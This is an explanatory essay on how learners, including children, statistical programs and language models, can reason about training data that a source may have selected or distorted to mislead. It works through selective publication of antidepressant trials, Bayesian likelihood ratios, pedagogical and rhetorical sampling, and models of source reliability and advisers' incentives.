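# How learners should treat training data that may be meant to mislead

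## Misleading data and the ways a learner can respond

Psychology, statistics and machine learning all study how to learn from misleading data. A learner is anything that forms beliefs or predictions from data, whether a child, an adult or a computer program. Learners get most of their data from sources such as people, websites and datasets. A source may be mistaken, share only part of its data, or deliberately mislead the learner, so how much the learner should believe the data depends on the source as well as the data itself.

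The antidepressant vilazodone gives a concrete case. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which sees the results of every trial a company runs to get a drug approved, had seven placebo-controlled trials of it on file. It judged two positive and five negative. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, searched the journals for all seven and found articles on the two positive trials and on none of the others. The published pair had enrolled 877 patients, the missing five 2,050. In the journals the drug beat placebo by 0.28 standard deviations; in the FDA's data, by 0.16. (The gap all but vanishes if one counts only doses that the FDA unambiguously approved, but under that rule the five unpublished trials drop out of the comparison altogether.)

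It is uncertain who kept the five trials out of print. An earlier paper by the same group with the same main title, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), covered 74 trials of older antidepressants. Going by the journals, 94% of those trials were positive, compared with 51% in the FDA's analysis. The paper could not establish whether companies had withheld manuscripts or editors had rejected them.

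Suppose the company chose which two of the seven trials to publish. The company is then a curator, a source that decides which data the learner sees. A doctor, a pupil writing an essay and a language model all read the two articles. Even if every number in them is correct, all three will think better of the drug than the seven trials warrant, unless they treat the source in a way that makes up for the missing five.

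### How data go wrong

An effective drug can fail a trial by chance, because patients vary and samples are small. Random error like this can go in either direction and shrinks as data accumulate, but steady bias remains. If the clinicians who score symptoms can guess which patients took the drug, and score them generously, every trial will overstate the drug's benefit, and adding another thousand patients will only make the wrong answer look more precise.

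The vilazodone articles need not contain either fault to mislead. They would still be selective truth, which is true statements or real observations that someone chose in order to produce a false belief. The selection process, meaning the rule for choosing which of the existing data to show, is misleading, and here the rule was to publish successes.

Such a rule can operate without anyone intending to deceive. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison in psychology in which 96% of standard papers reported positive results, against 44% of Registered Reports, which are guaranteed publication whatever the outcome. Some of that difference may come from the kinds of hypothesis submitted to each format, but probably not all of it.

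Results can also be partly omitted. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* examined 74 antidepressant trials and found 32 without an article of their own. Only nine of these did not appear in any article. The other 23 appeared in articles that pooled several trials, mostly without their individual results on the question they were designed to answer. Wording can mislead too. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study "spin", which is reporting that overstates a treatment's benefit. In one abstract, a drug that had failed to beat its comparator was described as "at least as effective".

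Falsehood is the plainer case, as when a source reports a trial that nobody ran. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes falsehood from selection. Machine teaching is the study of how to choose training data so that a learner ends up with a particular belief. In the paper's scheme, an honest teacher may pick any example but must label it correctly, while a lying teacher may give any example any label.

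Data poisoning means placing material, true or false, in a training set to change what the trained model believes or does. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that keeps adjusting itself to incoming mail. An attacker who knows how it adjusts sends messages designed to shift its threshold until certain spam gets through. The attacker doesn't need any single message to persuade anyone. They start with the model they want and find the smallest change to the data that will produce it.

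### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule states how much any of this evidence should move a belief. With two rival hypotheses it takes its simplest form in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under its rival. Suppose a drug that works gets positive results in half its trials, which is close to the FDA's figure for the older antidepressants, and a useless drug gets them in one trial out of twenty. A positive trial then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.05, or 10. A doctor who starts at odds of 1 to 4 that the drug works (a probability of 20%) moves to 10 to 4 after one positive trial and to 25 to 1 (96%) after two.

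A negative trial has a ratio of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and five of them multiply to about 0.04. Two successes and five failures together therefore have a ratio of about 4, so a doctor who sees all seven trials ends at roughly even odds. The difference between 96% and 50% comes entirely from the five reports that the reader never saw. The prior and error rates are invented, and a pass-or-fail count ignores the size of the effects, so this calculation doesn't show whether vilazodone works.

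Logarithms turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, which makes separate pieces of evidence easy to compare. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed language models real experimental results one at a time and asked after each how probable a biological hypothesis was. They measured each result by how much it changed the model's log-odds. The models tended to change their estimates more than the eventual outcomes justified, though nobody had picked the results to mislead them.

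Bayes' rule holds whatever the source's motives, but those motives change which event the learner has to explain. If a drug is useless, two trials are unlikely to both come out positive. It is much more likely that the company would publish two positive trials if it ran many and published only those that succeeded.

### Four responses to a doubtful source

The doctor might reject the company's articles outright, which means giving them a likelihood ratio of 1. This prevents the company from misleading the doctor, but it also discards sound data on 877 patients.

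Discounting is a milder response, in which the doctor updates less than the data would warrant if they had come from an honest, unselective source. Halving the weight on the logarithmic scale reduces a likelihood ratio of 100 to 10 and leaves the doctor with final odds of 2.5 to 1. Discounting works well for some faults. For example, Igoe and colleagues point out that multiplying each of a model's updates by one measured fraction would correct its overreaction on average.

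Strictly, discounting data changes how much a learner updates, but not in which direction. However suspicious the doctor is, two discounted successes still count in the drug's favour. Reinterpreting the data means asking what this source would have shown if the drug worked and what it would have shown if it did not, so the same data can count for the drug, against it or not at all. If the doctor knows that the company ran seven trials and publishes every success, the five unpublished trials count as five failures, and the odds that the drug works fall to about even. If the company had to publish everything, the two articles deserve full weight. A company's report that its own drug failed may deserve more belief than the same report from a rival. A source that always states the opposite of the truth is as informative as an honest one to a learner who knows that it does this.

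All of this takes knowledge of the source that the learner probably lacks. Checking the claims can supply that knowledge or make it unnecessary. Turner and colleagues extracted trial results from the FDA's reviews and matched them, trial by trial, with the journal articles. The work was slow, and it was possible only because the law had created a second record that the drug companies could not edit. Most claims a learner meets have no such record.

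### Epistemic vigilance

People deal with doubtful sources every day, mostly without calculating anything. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have a set of mental mechanisms, which they call epistemic vigilance, for guarding against misinformation from others. These mechanisms can assess the source or the content.

A reliable source must be competent, in that it has genuine information, and honest, in that it means to share it. A source can easily have one quality without the other. In one example, Joan is a good guide to Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Similarly, the drug company is clearly competent, since it holds all seven results, but it may not be honest about them.

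Vigilance towards content means assessing the claim itself. A listener can accept a valid proof or reject a contradiction no matter who it comes from, but has to compare nearly every other claim with what they already believe. Sperber and colleagues think this takes little effort, because understanding a remark already brings the relevant beliefs to mind. Suppose someone believes that Gil is a doctor and hears from Lucy, whom they trust, that he is 22. They must then conclude that either Gil is not a doctor or Lucy is less reliable than she seemed. A claim can therefore change the listener's view of its source as well as its subject, and a fixed discount doesn't account for this.

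Sperber and colleagues base their case for the existence of vigilance on the differing interests of listeners and speakers. Listeners want true and relevant information, while speakers want to produce some effect in listeners and do best to say whatever will produce it, true or false. These interests often overlap but rarely coincide. If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them, and the losses could cancel or even outweigh what listeners gain from communication. Since people nevertheless communicate constantly, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners must calibrate their trust well enough for communication to be beneficial on average, and that the capacity to do so evolved along with communication. They compare this to walking through a crowd, where people trust one another not to collide because everyone stays somewhat watchful.

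The inference is plausible, but it goes from the survival of communication to a mechanism that would explain it, and it leaves open how good the calibration is. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues had argued for a rival view, that people automatically accept what they hear and reject it only afterwards, with effort. Their evidence came from experiments in which participants read statements about the meanings of supposed Hopi words, each followed by the signal "true" or "false". When the experimenters distracted participants during the signal, the participants later tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody had a reason to care what a "Monishna" was. A later experiment used statements whose falsity would matter, such as one about whether a man is a good father, and found no automatic acceptance.

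Even a vigilant reader could miss the problem with vilazodone, because the company is competent and the articles are coherent and agree with each other. Only a reader who considers what the company wants, and what else it might have in its files, has grounds for doubt.

### How misleading text reaches a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text by assigning a probability to each possible next word, given the words before it. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous collection of text, repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to make that text more probable. Much of the text comes from web scraping, the automatic downloading of web pages in bulk. Developers filter what they collect, but pretraining itself rewards matching the text whether or not it is true. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, chosen set of text, such as questions with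 good answers.

Both kinds of training change the model's parameters, so their effects last. Text that a user or a search tool adds to the prompt does not change the parameters, so it affects only the responses the model generates from that prompt.

The two vilazodone articles could arrive by any of these routes, but the five missing reports could not arrive by any of them. In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) proposes measuring the resulting skew with the "null result gap", which is the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successes minus the share that are true or replicate. Chauhan estimates these shares at 92% and 36% for psychology, a gap of 0.56, but offers the figure only as an order of magnitude. Search tools may widen the gap, because a query about whether a treatment works tends to resemble the abstracts that claim it does. Lee argues that models trained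 on this literature will overestimate how often experiments succeed, and has proposed but not yet run a test in which models predict the results of finished clinical trials.

There is direct evidence of how models respond to misleading text in the prompt. Yun and colleagues gave 22 models from the 2023–24 generation two versions of abstracts about cancer trials that had failed on their main outcomes, one with spin and one without. Spin raised human experts' ratings of the treatment's benefit by 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 10, and it raised every model's ratings by more. Yet many of the models could spot spin when asked; the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was right 97% of the time. Recognising a doubtful source and responding to it appropriately are evidently separate abilities, at least in models of that age.

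A more basic difficulty is that standard learning methods don't account for the possibility that someone selected the training data. They assume that examples are independent draws from one distribution. Zhu and colleagues note that learners typically keep this assumption even when someone has deliberately constructed the data.

To illustrate the power this gives a curator, they describe a learner that must locate a cut-off between 0 and 1, where numbers below the cut-off are negative and the rest are positive. The learner needs about a thousand random examples to get within 0.001 of the cut-off. A helpful teacher can do this with two, one just below the cut-off and one just above. A hostile curator can use the same freedom to mislead the learner with only correct labels. If the cut-off is 0.3, the curator can show a negative at 0.29 and a positive at 0.9, and a learner that picks the midpoint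 will settle near 0.6. The curator can then add a thousand correctly labelled examples from outside that interval. These won't change the learner's answer, but if the learner takes them for random draws, it will now consider that answer accurate to about 0.001.

A learner that knows how its examples were chosen can avoid being misled, and it also benefits when the examples were chosen to help it. Zhu and colleagues describe learners that expect a helpful teacher and rank the possible answers in the same order as the teacher. These learners need fewer examples than learners in the classical model of teaching, because they learn from the teacher's choice of an example as well as from the example itself.

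## How selection changes what data show

A curator's choice of data can be informative whenever it depends on what is true, even if the curator hopes to mislead. To use the information, the learner has to put the curator into Bayes' rule:

P(h | data shown) ∝ P(data shown | h, selection process) × P(h)

Here h is a hypothesis and P(h) is its prior probability. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the learner computes the right-hand side for every hypothesis and rescales the results to sum to one.

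The likelihood, P(data shown | h, selection process), is the probability that the learner would see these data if hypothesis h were true. First, the world produces a complete record, such as the results of every trial a company ran, with a probability that depends on h. Then the curator picks part of the record to show. To calculate the likelihood, the learner multiplies the probability of each possible complete record under h by the probability that the curator would show these data from it, then adds up the products. If the curator picks without regard to the results, the learner would get the same answer by ignoring the unseen data. Otherwise, the likelihood also depends on what the unseen data could have been.

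### Where an example comes from

*A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) distinguishes three selection processes, and an invented example shows how much they can differ. A pet shop holds 100 animals, 20 of them cats. A visitor is learning a foreign word that is equally likely to mean "cat" or "animal", and sees one example of it, a cat.

In weak sampling, someone picks an animal at random from the whole shop and then states whether the word applies to it. The chance of picking this cat is 1/100 whatever the word means, and the word applies to it under both meanings. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the visitor learns nothing about which meaning is right.

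In strong sampling, someone picks at random from the things the word applies to. This cat has a 1/20 chance of being picked if the word means "cat" and a 1/100 chance if it means "animal", so picking it favours "cat" by 5 to 1. Three cats in a row, allowing repeats, would favour "cat" by 5 × 5 × 5, or 125, to 1. Psychologists call this the size principle. Among hypotheses that fit the examples, the narrower ones gain with every further example.

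Pedagogical sampling is the choice of a helpful teacher, who picks whatever will raise the learner's belief in the truth. Shafto and colleagues write the probability that a teacher of h picks data d as

P(d | h) ∝ P<sub>learner</sub>(h | d)<sup>α</sup>

where α measures how reliably the teacher picks the best example. Take α as 1 and a learner who assumes strong sampling. After seeing a cat, that learner gives "animal" a probability of only 1/6, but a parrot would make them certain of it. A teacher of "animal" is therefore six times as likely to pick any given non-cat as any given cat, which brings the chance of this cat down to 1/500. A teacher of "cat" still picks it with a chance of 1/20, so the ratio is now 25. In the full model the teacher's choice and the learner's inference each depend on the other, and repeating the step pushes the ratio higher still.

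A hostile curator who wants the visitor to think that the word means "cat" will show a cat whatever the word really means, so the ratio is back to 1. The same true example has now given ratios of 1, 5, 25 and 1, depending only on how it was selected.

People seem to adjust, at least roughly, for how examples are selected. Shafto and colleagues cite experiments in which children and adults extended a new word less widely after three examples than after one, as the size principle implies. They also cite a study in which infants showed surprise when a blindfolded person drew improbable balls from a box, but not much when the person could see inside and choose. In their own "teaching games", adults chose examples to teach a concept and guessed concepts from a teacher's examples, and the model fitted both roles well. *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction* (Fernbach,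 2006) found that people followed the size principle more often when strong sampling was explicit, but still did not follow it consistently.

### Three successes from ten patients

The same calculation applies to medical evidence. A treatment succeeds in either 70% or 30% of patients, and a doctor initially considers the two rates equally likely. The doctor knows that a clinic has treated ten patients but sees the results of only three, all successes.

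| Selection process | Chance of seeing three successes if the rate is 70% | Chance if the rate is 30% | Likelihood ratio | Doctor's final probability of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 34.3% | 2.7% | 12.7 | 93% |
| Promoter shows the best three | 99.8% | 61.7% | 1.6 | 62% |
| Opponent shows the worst three | 2.8% | 0.0006% | about 4,800 | 99.98% |
| Opponent shows three failures if there are three, otherwise three successes | 38.3% | 0.16% | about 240 | 99.6% |
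| Even chance of promoter or random pick | 67.1% | 32.2% | 2.1 | 68% |

With a random pick, the ratio is 0.7³/0.3³. The other seven patients drop out of the sum.

A promoter who wants the doctor to believe in the treatment can show three successes whenever at least three of the ten patients recovered. That is almost certain with the better treatment, but it also happens 62% of the time with the worse one. The more patients the promoter had to choose from, the weaker the three successes are as evidence. If there were only three patients, the promoter would be 12.7 times as likely to have three successes to show with the better treatment as with the worse one. With five patients the ratio would be 5.1, and with twenty, 1.04.

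An opponent of the treatment has the reverse incentive. If the worst three results are all successes, the doctor can infer that all ten patients recovered, and the ratio is (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800. A slight change in the opponent's rule makes a large difference. An opponent who wants a uniform story might show three failures if there are at least three, and three successes otherwise. This opponent could be hiding one or two failures behind the three successes, so the ratio falls to about 240, which is still far stronger evidence than a random pick would give.

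Often the doctor won't know whether the curator is a promoter or picks at random. If they think the two equally likely, they should average the chances in each column of the table before dividing. This gives a ratio of 2.1, much nearer to the promoter's 1.6 than to the random pick's 12.7, because a promoter produces three successes far more often than a random pick does. Seeing three successes therefore raises the doctor's probability that the source is a promoter from 50% to 81%. Averaging the two ratios themselves would give about 7, which is wrong because it ignores this evidence about the source.

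Discounting the evidence could reproduce only part of this. Cutting its weight by about four fifths on the logarithmic scale would turn 12.7 into 1.6, but no discount could turn 12.7 into 240. A doctor who automatically discounts everything from interested parties will judge the promoter's evidence roughly correctly but badly underestimate the opponent's.

### Weak evidence that backfires

Suppose the promoter instead shows two successes and one failure. If these three patients had been picked at random, the results would mildly favour the treatment, with a ratio of 7/3. But if the promoter shows the best three of ten, only two patients recovered in all, and the odds are about 161 to 1 against the higher success rate. The doctor should end up less confident in the treatment than at the even odds they started with.

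Weak evidence for a claim can make people believe the claim less, which psychologists call the weak evidence effect. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, give the example of a prosecutor whose whole case is circumstantial testimony from one witness. The testimony points towards guilt, but a juror may reasonably become more inclined to acquit, because a prosecutor with stronger evidence would have used it.

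Barnett and colleagues change one thing in the formula for the helpful teacher. Their persuader picks data according to how far they would raise belief in the persuader's preferred conclusion, whether or not it is true. They call this selection process "rhetorical sampling". The parameter β replaces α and measures how strongly the persuader pursues this aim. At β = 0, the persuader chooses at random and the listener can take the data at face value. As β grows, the listener becomes surer that the persuader has shown the best available evidence for that conclusion.

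The Stick Contest is a game designed to test the model. A judge must decide whether the average length of five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, is above or below five inches. Two contestants can see the sticks, and each may reveal one to the judge. One contestant earns money if the judge decides "longer", the other if the judge decides "shorter". They can't invent sticks, so they can mislead the judge only through their choice of which stick to reveal. The judge knows the rules and what each contestant stands to gain.

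A six-inch stick from the "longer" contestant is weak evidence. If the stick were chosen at random, the expected average of the five would be 5.2 inches, slightly favouring "longer", but if it is the longest of the five, the expected average is only about four inches.

Barnett and colleagues first showed participants sticks of two, four, seven, eight and nine inches and asked which one each contestant would reveal first. The participants then acted as judge, saw a stick and marked their belief on a slider, where 50 was neutral and higher numbers favoured the contestant. Of the 723 people in the final sample, 485 had expected contestants to lead with their strongest stick. When these people saw weak evidence (six inches from the "longer" side, or four from the "shorter" side), their average rating was 34.7, so the evidence counted against the contestant who showed it. The average was 50.1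 among the 238 who had not expected the strongest stick. An earlier sample of 708 people showed a similar pattern, with an average of 37.5 among those who had expected the strongest stick.

The 238 were not obviously careless. They passed stricter attention checks almost as often as the others (86% against 89%), and some of them wrote thoughtful reasons for expecting a weaker stick. They may even have been sensible not to move. In the ten-patient example, a doctor who thinks a promoter and a random pick are equally likely should barely react to two successes and a failure, since the ratio is 1.05. But the probability that the source is a promoter drops from 50% to 27%. Admitting a failure makes a source look more honest, so a curator who foresees this has a reason to admit one.

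The link between what people expected of the contestants and how they judged the stick is good evidence for the persuader model. Comparing how well different models fit the data gives weaker support. In one rival model, the contestant's motives play no role, and people count any piece of evidence that falls below a minimum standard against the claim. This rival scored −13.3 on a measure that penalises complexity, where lower is better. The best version of the persuader model in Barnett and colleagues' main comparison scored −16.4, and a more elaborate version, which allows for contestants who try not to look biased, scored −18.3. Each score has a standard error of roughly 9, so gaps of 3 to 5 hardly separate the models. In their simulations of the judgments, the persuader model also needed a general downward shift of about 13 points on the slider's scale, so it alone doesn't explain all the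 low ratings.

The rival account does not explain why the effect should appear mainly in people who expect contestants to lead with their strongest stick. However, this link is a correlation, because Barnett and colleagues measured expectations rather than manipulating them. They also always asked about the contestants before asking for a judgment, which may have prompted participants to think about motives. They suggest training people on contestants who lead with strong or weak sticks, which would test more directly whether expectations cause the effect.

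### A machine learner that models its teacher

The same reasoning can be built into a program that learns by adjusting its parameters. In *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021) set up a teacher program that has the correct parameters and a learner program that does not. At each step, the teacher receives 20 correctly labelled examples drawn at random and picks the one it estimates would bring an ordinary learner closest to the correct parameters.

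A naive learner only adjusts its parameters to fit the chosen example. The teacher-aware learner tries to raise both the probability of the example's label, given the parameters, and the probability that a teacher aiming for those parameters would have picked this example out of the 20. The product of these two probabilities approximates the likelihood in the selection formula.

In practice, the learner takes the naive step, then a further step based on how the chosen example differs from the others in the batch. A setting that Yuan and colleagues also call β controls the size of the further step. At zero, the learner is an ordinary one that assumes examples are chosen at random. A positive value makes it treat examples as chosen to help it, and a negative value as chosen to hinder it.

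With a helpful teacher, the aware learner settled near the right answer within 2,000 steps on tasks where the naive learner usually got only part of the way. Yuan and colleagues then had the teacher always pick the least helpful of the 20 examples, while still labelling them correctly. They repeated all their earlier experiments, including image classification, simplifying equations and working out the rewards on a map from someone's movements. The naive learner barely improved, while the aware learner, with β set to a negative value, improved steadily.

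This shows that a learner can make progress on true examples that an adversary has picked to be useless, but this learner had advantages that few people given selected data have. Yuan and colleagues set the sign of β by hand, so the learner didn't have to work out that its teacher was hostile. It could also see labelled examples that the teacher had passed over. (With a helpful teacher, seeing one of these was enough to beat the naive learner.) A doctor reading two published trials cannot see the other five. The adversary also aimed only to slow learning. A curator trying to instil a particular false belief would choose different examples, and Yuan and colleagues did not test such a curator.

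Researchers tested what happens when the learner's assumptions about its teacher are wrong. Twenty university students replaced the program that had been teaching, choosing among ten arrows at a time to show the learner where the good and bad squares lay on a small map. The aware learner still did better than the naive one, although it assumed that people teach as the program does. It did worse than it had with the program, presumably because people don't quite teach that way. When the teacher picked arrows at random, the aware learner lost its advantage and its results varied much more, because it treated the random choices as deliberate.

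A learner that models the source of its data can also correct for a well-meaning teacher's mistakes. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a teacher designs a single data point to lead a learner to the value 1. The teacher knows that the learner pulls its estimates towards zero, but the pull is twice as strong as the teacher thinks, so a learner that takes the data point at face value arrives at 2/3. If the learner knows what the teacher assumed about it, it can work out that the teacher meant 1.

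### How much the learner must know about the curator

All these learners need a roughly correct model of the curator, and the data determine how accurate it must be. With three successes from a promoter, the ratio always lies between 1 and 12.7, however many patients the clinic treated. A doctor with only a vague idea of how many patients there were will misjudge the strength of the evidence, but can be sure that it doesn't count against the treatment.

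A mistake about how many patients the promoter had to choose from matters more when the report shows two successes and a failure. If there were three patients, the result favours the treatment by 7 to 3. If there were four, it favours neither hypothesis, and if there were five, it counts against the treatment by 7 to 3. A doctor who misjudges that number by one or two can therefore update in the wrong direction, even if they are right about the promoter's motive.

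Mistaking a promoter's selection of patients for a random one is worse than the opposite mistake. Suppose the treatment works in only 30% of patients. Three patients picked at random would all be successes 2.7% of the time, so a doctor who correctly assumes random selection is rarely misled. If a promoter picked the patients and the doctor still assumed random selection, the doctor would see three successes 62% of the time, and each time would become 93% confident in the wrong success rate. A doctor who mistook a random pick for a promoter's would be only 62% confident after three successes, when 93% confidence would be justified.

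Participants in the Stick Contest knew who would gain from each verdict and how many sticks there were. Outside a game, the learner usually has to infer the curator's motives from the curator's record or from the data in question.

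## Inferring whether a source knows and wants to tell the truth

A learner who doesn't know what a source wants can treat the source's character as one more thing to find out. The learner gives a probability to every combination of a fact and a type of source, and updates them all at once:

P(h, r | claim) ∝ P(claim | h, r) × P(h) × P(r)

Here h is a hypothesis about the world and r is a type of source, such as honest or deceptive. Multiplying the two priors assumes that the source's type is unrelated to the fact in question. The learner sums the results over all types to get its new belief about the world, and over all hypotheses to get its new belief about the source, so one claim can change both beliefs.

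### Liars, guessers and a question with a known answer

A traveller asks a stranger whether the museum is open today, and the stranger says yes. If the stranger tells the truth with probability t, the likelihood ratio in favour of "open" is t/(1 − t). At t = 0.9 the ratio is 9, and at t = 0.1 it is 1/9, which is equally strong evidence that the museum is shut. A known liar is therefore as useful as a truth-teller, but only for yes-or-no questions. If a liar names the day of the week on which the museum closes, the traveller can rule out only that day, leaving six.

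At t = 0.5 the answer is worthless, whether the stranger is guessing or is equally likely to be a perfect truth-teller or a perfect liar. In the second case, however, the traveller can also ask something they already know, such as what day it is. The reply shows whether the stranger is a truth-teller or a liar, so the traveller can work out from the stranger's other answer whether the museum is open. Asking a guesser what day it is doesn't help. If the truth-teller is instead right 90% of the time and the liar 10% of the time, one correct answer raises the probability that the stranger is a truth-teller from 50% to 90%, and the stranger's next claim is then 82% likely to be true.

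All this assumes that the stranger treats every question alike. A clever liar will tell the truth about things that are easy to check, such as the day of the week, so a check is most informative when the source doesn't know which claims the learner can check.

Honesty is also of little use without knowledge. If the stranger's own belief is right with probability c and they report it honestly with probability q, otherwise saying the opposite, then

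t = qc + (1 − q)(1 − c)

Suppose a stranger answers a yes-or-no question. Let c be the chance that the stranger's belief is correct, q the chance that they say what they believe rather than the opposite, and t the chance that their answer is true. When c is 0.5, t is 0.5 however honest the stranger is. When c is 0.9 and q is 0.8, t is 0.74, and if the answer turns out to be false, there is a 69% chance it was a lie rather than a mistake. Psychologists have fitted a model that includes both knowledge and honesty to children's choices of informant.

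### Trust when nothing can be checked

A claim can change the learner's trust in its source even if the learner never finds out whether it was true. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares the two leading accounts of how this works. In one, by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one says "yes" with a fixed probability regardless of the truth.

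Suppose a source has an even chance of being reliable, an unreliable source says "yes" half the time, and the learner thinks a claim is only 10% likely. When the source asserts the claim, its probability rises to 25%, while the probability that the source is reliable drops from 50% to 17%. If the learner had thought the claim 90% likely, trust in the source would have risen to 64%. In general, an assertion raises trust when the claim's prior probability is higher than the chance that an unreliable source would assert it.

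Agreement between sources can reverse the loss of trust. If a second, independent source with the same prior makes the same unlikely claim, the claim's probability rises to 50% and trust in each source rises to 33%. After a third source the figures are 75% and 50%, and after a fourth, 90% and 60%. If the later sources copied the first, the figures should not change. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested the model on people, using sources that were independent or that shared a background. Participants at first trusted a source less after it endorsed an unlikely hypothesis, as the model predicts.

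In Erik Olsson's model, the other account, the learner spreads probability over every possible accuracy from 0 to 1 instead of over two types of source. The model therefore allows for uninformative sources and for systematically wrong ones, including liars, whom the simpler model leaves out. Merdes and colleagues found in simulations that the two models behave surprisingly alike in some respects and differ in others, and they concluded that important questions about how a learner ought to revise trust remain open. A learner who starts with a confident mistake may take honest correction as a sign that the source is unreliable.

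### Advice from someone with a stake

Reliability models record how often a source is right. They don't explain why a source should be right about one subject and wrong about another, which usually depends on what the source stands to gain. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, start from those gains. Their speaker gives advice in order to influence what a listener does. If the listener takes action a, the listener receives R<sub>L</sub>(a) and the speaker R<sub>S</sub>(a). The speaker values the action at

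λR<sub>L</sub>(a) + (1 − λ)R<sub>S</sub>(a)

where λ is the speaker's benevolence. At λ = 1 the speaker cares only about the listener, and at λ = 0 only about themselves.

To choose what to say, the speaker imagines a naive listener who believes every remark and tends to act on it. Each possible remark u gets a score, which is the value of every action weighted by the chance that the naive listener would take it after hearing u. The speaker then picks remarks with probability

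P(u) ∝ exp(β × Σ<sub>a</sub> [λR<sub>L</sub>(a) + (1 − λ)R<sub>S</sub>(a)] × P<sub>naive</sub>(a | u))

where β measures how consistently the speaker chooses the remark with the highest score.

A vigilant listener inverts this calculation to infer R<sub>L</sub>. For each possible value of R<sub>L</sub>, they work out how probable the remark would have been, averaging over anything they don't know about λ and R<sub>S</sub>, and multiply by the prior. The model assumes the speaker knows what every action is worth to both sides, so it doesn't account for competence.

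In a simple example of the calculation, a customer is choosing a product with an adviser's help. Half of all products are good, and the adviser knows which. There is a 60% chance that the adviser is wholly benevolent (λ = 1) and recommends only good products, and a 40% chance that they are wholly selfish (λ = 0). Nobody makes mistakes, and the customer knows how the adviser earns money.

| Adviser's reward | What a selfish adviser does | Chance of a recommendation if the product is good | Chance if it is bad | Probability that a recommended product is good | Probability that its adviser is benevolent |
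|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Recommends half of all products at random | 80% | 20% | 80% | 60% |
| Commission on any sale | Recommends everything | 100% | 40% | 71% | 43% |
| Gains only if the product is good | Recommends only good products | 100% | 0% | 100% | 60% |

Without a commission, the selfish adviser doesn't care what the customer buys. The 80% figure assumes that such a person recommends at random. If indifferent people told the truth out of habit, it would be 100%. With a commission, the recommendation is weaker evidence about the product, because the adviser may have made it for the money. The recommendation also lowers the customer's opinion of the adviser. In the last row, the customer can believe even an adviser they know to be selfish.

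But the commission makes a warning more credible. Only a benevolent adviser would give up the money, so if an adviser on commission advises against a product, the customer can be sure it is bad. The same warning from an adviser with nothing at stake would leave a 20% chance that the product was good.

Real advisers usually have mixed motives, so λ can take any value in between. Suppose a good product is worth 1 to the customer, a bad one −1 and the commission 1 to the adviser, β is 5, and a naive customer buys whatever the adviser recommends and nothing else. If the customer knows that λ is 0.8, a commission reduces the probability that a recommended product is good only from 98% to 95%. If the customer knows that λ is 0.4, the probability falls from 88% to 58%, because the commission now outweighs the adviser's concern for the customer. A listener should therefore worry more about an incentive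 when the adviser cares less about them.

### How people judge advisers on commission

*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, a later paper, calls this kind of reasoning *rational vigilance* and tests the model in two preregistered experiments. The first had 626 participants in the United States, who each read about advice on a credit card, a house or a medical prescription. In the credit card version, the advice came from a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, who would receive a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. For each of the 16 combinations, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the card was a much better choice for them than others. They also rated how much each adviser cared about them and how desirable each bonus was, and the researchers used these ratings as inputs to the model.

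People believed the recommendation more when the adviser seemed benevolent and less when the bonus was large. As the model predicts, the bonus had less effect when the adviser seemed more benevolent. Across the 16 combinations, the model's average predictions correlated with people's average ratings at .96 for credit cards, .94 for houses and .99 for prescriptions.

These correlations are less decisive than they sound. The researchers fitted three parameters to the participants' answers: one for the speaker's consistency, one for the naive listener's, and one that rescaled the ratings of benevolence. Averaging also hides a good deal of variation, since the median correlation for a single participant was .74. A crude rule with no fitted parameters, benevolence minus incentive, predicted the overall ratings slightly better than the Bayesian model. The Bayesian model did better only when the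 researchers looked at how much each increase in the bonus changed a rating, which is where the interaction shows.

The second experiment, with 555 participants, separated the two accounts by tying the adviser's reward to the participant's. The credit card company split the bonus equally between adviser and participant, houses with high commissions were being sold urgently at steep discounts, and drug companies paid doctors according to their past success with patients. Larger rewards then made people rate the recommended option more highly. The Bayesian model, with two more fitted parameters for the link between the rewards, correlated with average ratings at .96 in all three settings. The subtraction rule's correlations were −.59 for credit cards, −.21 for houses and −.49 for prescriptions.

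So people don't automatically distrust anyone who profits from their advice. But the rise in ratings is weaker evidence that they reason about honesty. Ratings may have risen because the offers themselves were better, since the card gave the new customer half of a $1,000 bonus and the house was steeply discounted. The researchers had also told participants beforehand how the rewards were linked, and excluded 83 people who didn't understand. They acknowledge that a rule that added the incentive instead of subtracting it would fit the second experiment well. No single rule of this kind fits both experiments, but people might switch between two rules.

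Participants in both experiments also had nothing to lose, and they judged imaginary advisers whose motives were spelled out. In an earlier pilot by Oktar and colleagues, which used the same credit card story with 77 adults, ratings of a card recommended by a stranger could fall below neutral, as if the recommendation counted against it. Their simulations had not allowed for this, but it would make sense if companies paid the largest bonuses to push their worst cards. *Under the Influence* (2026) has since extended the idea to machines by building a running estimate of λ into software that screens advice to language models.

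### Selective truths from an unknown speaker

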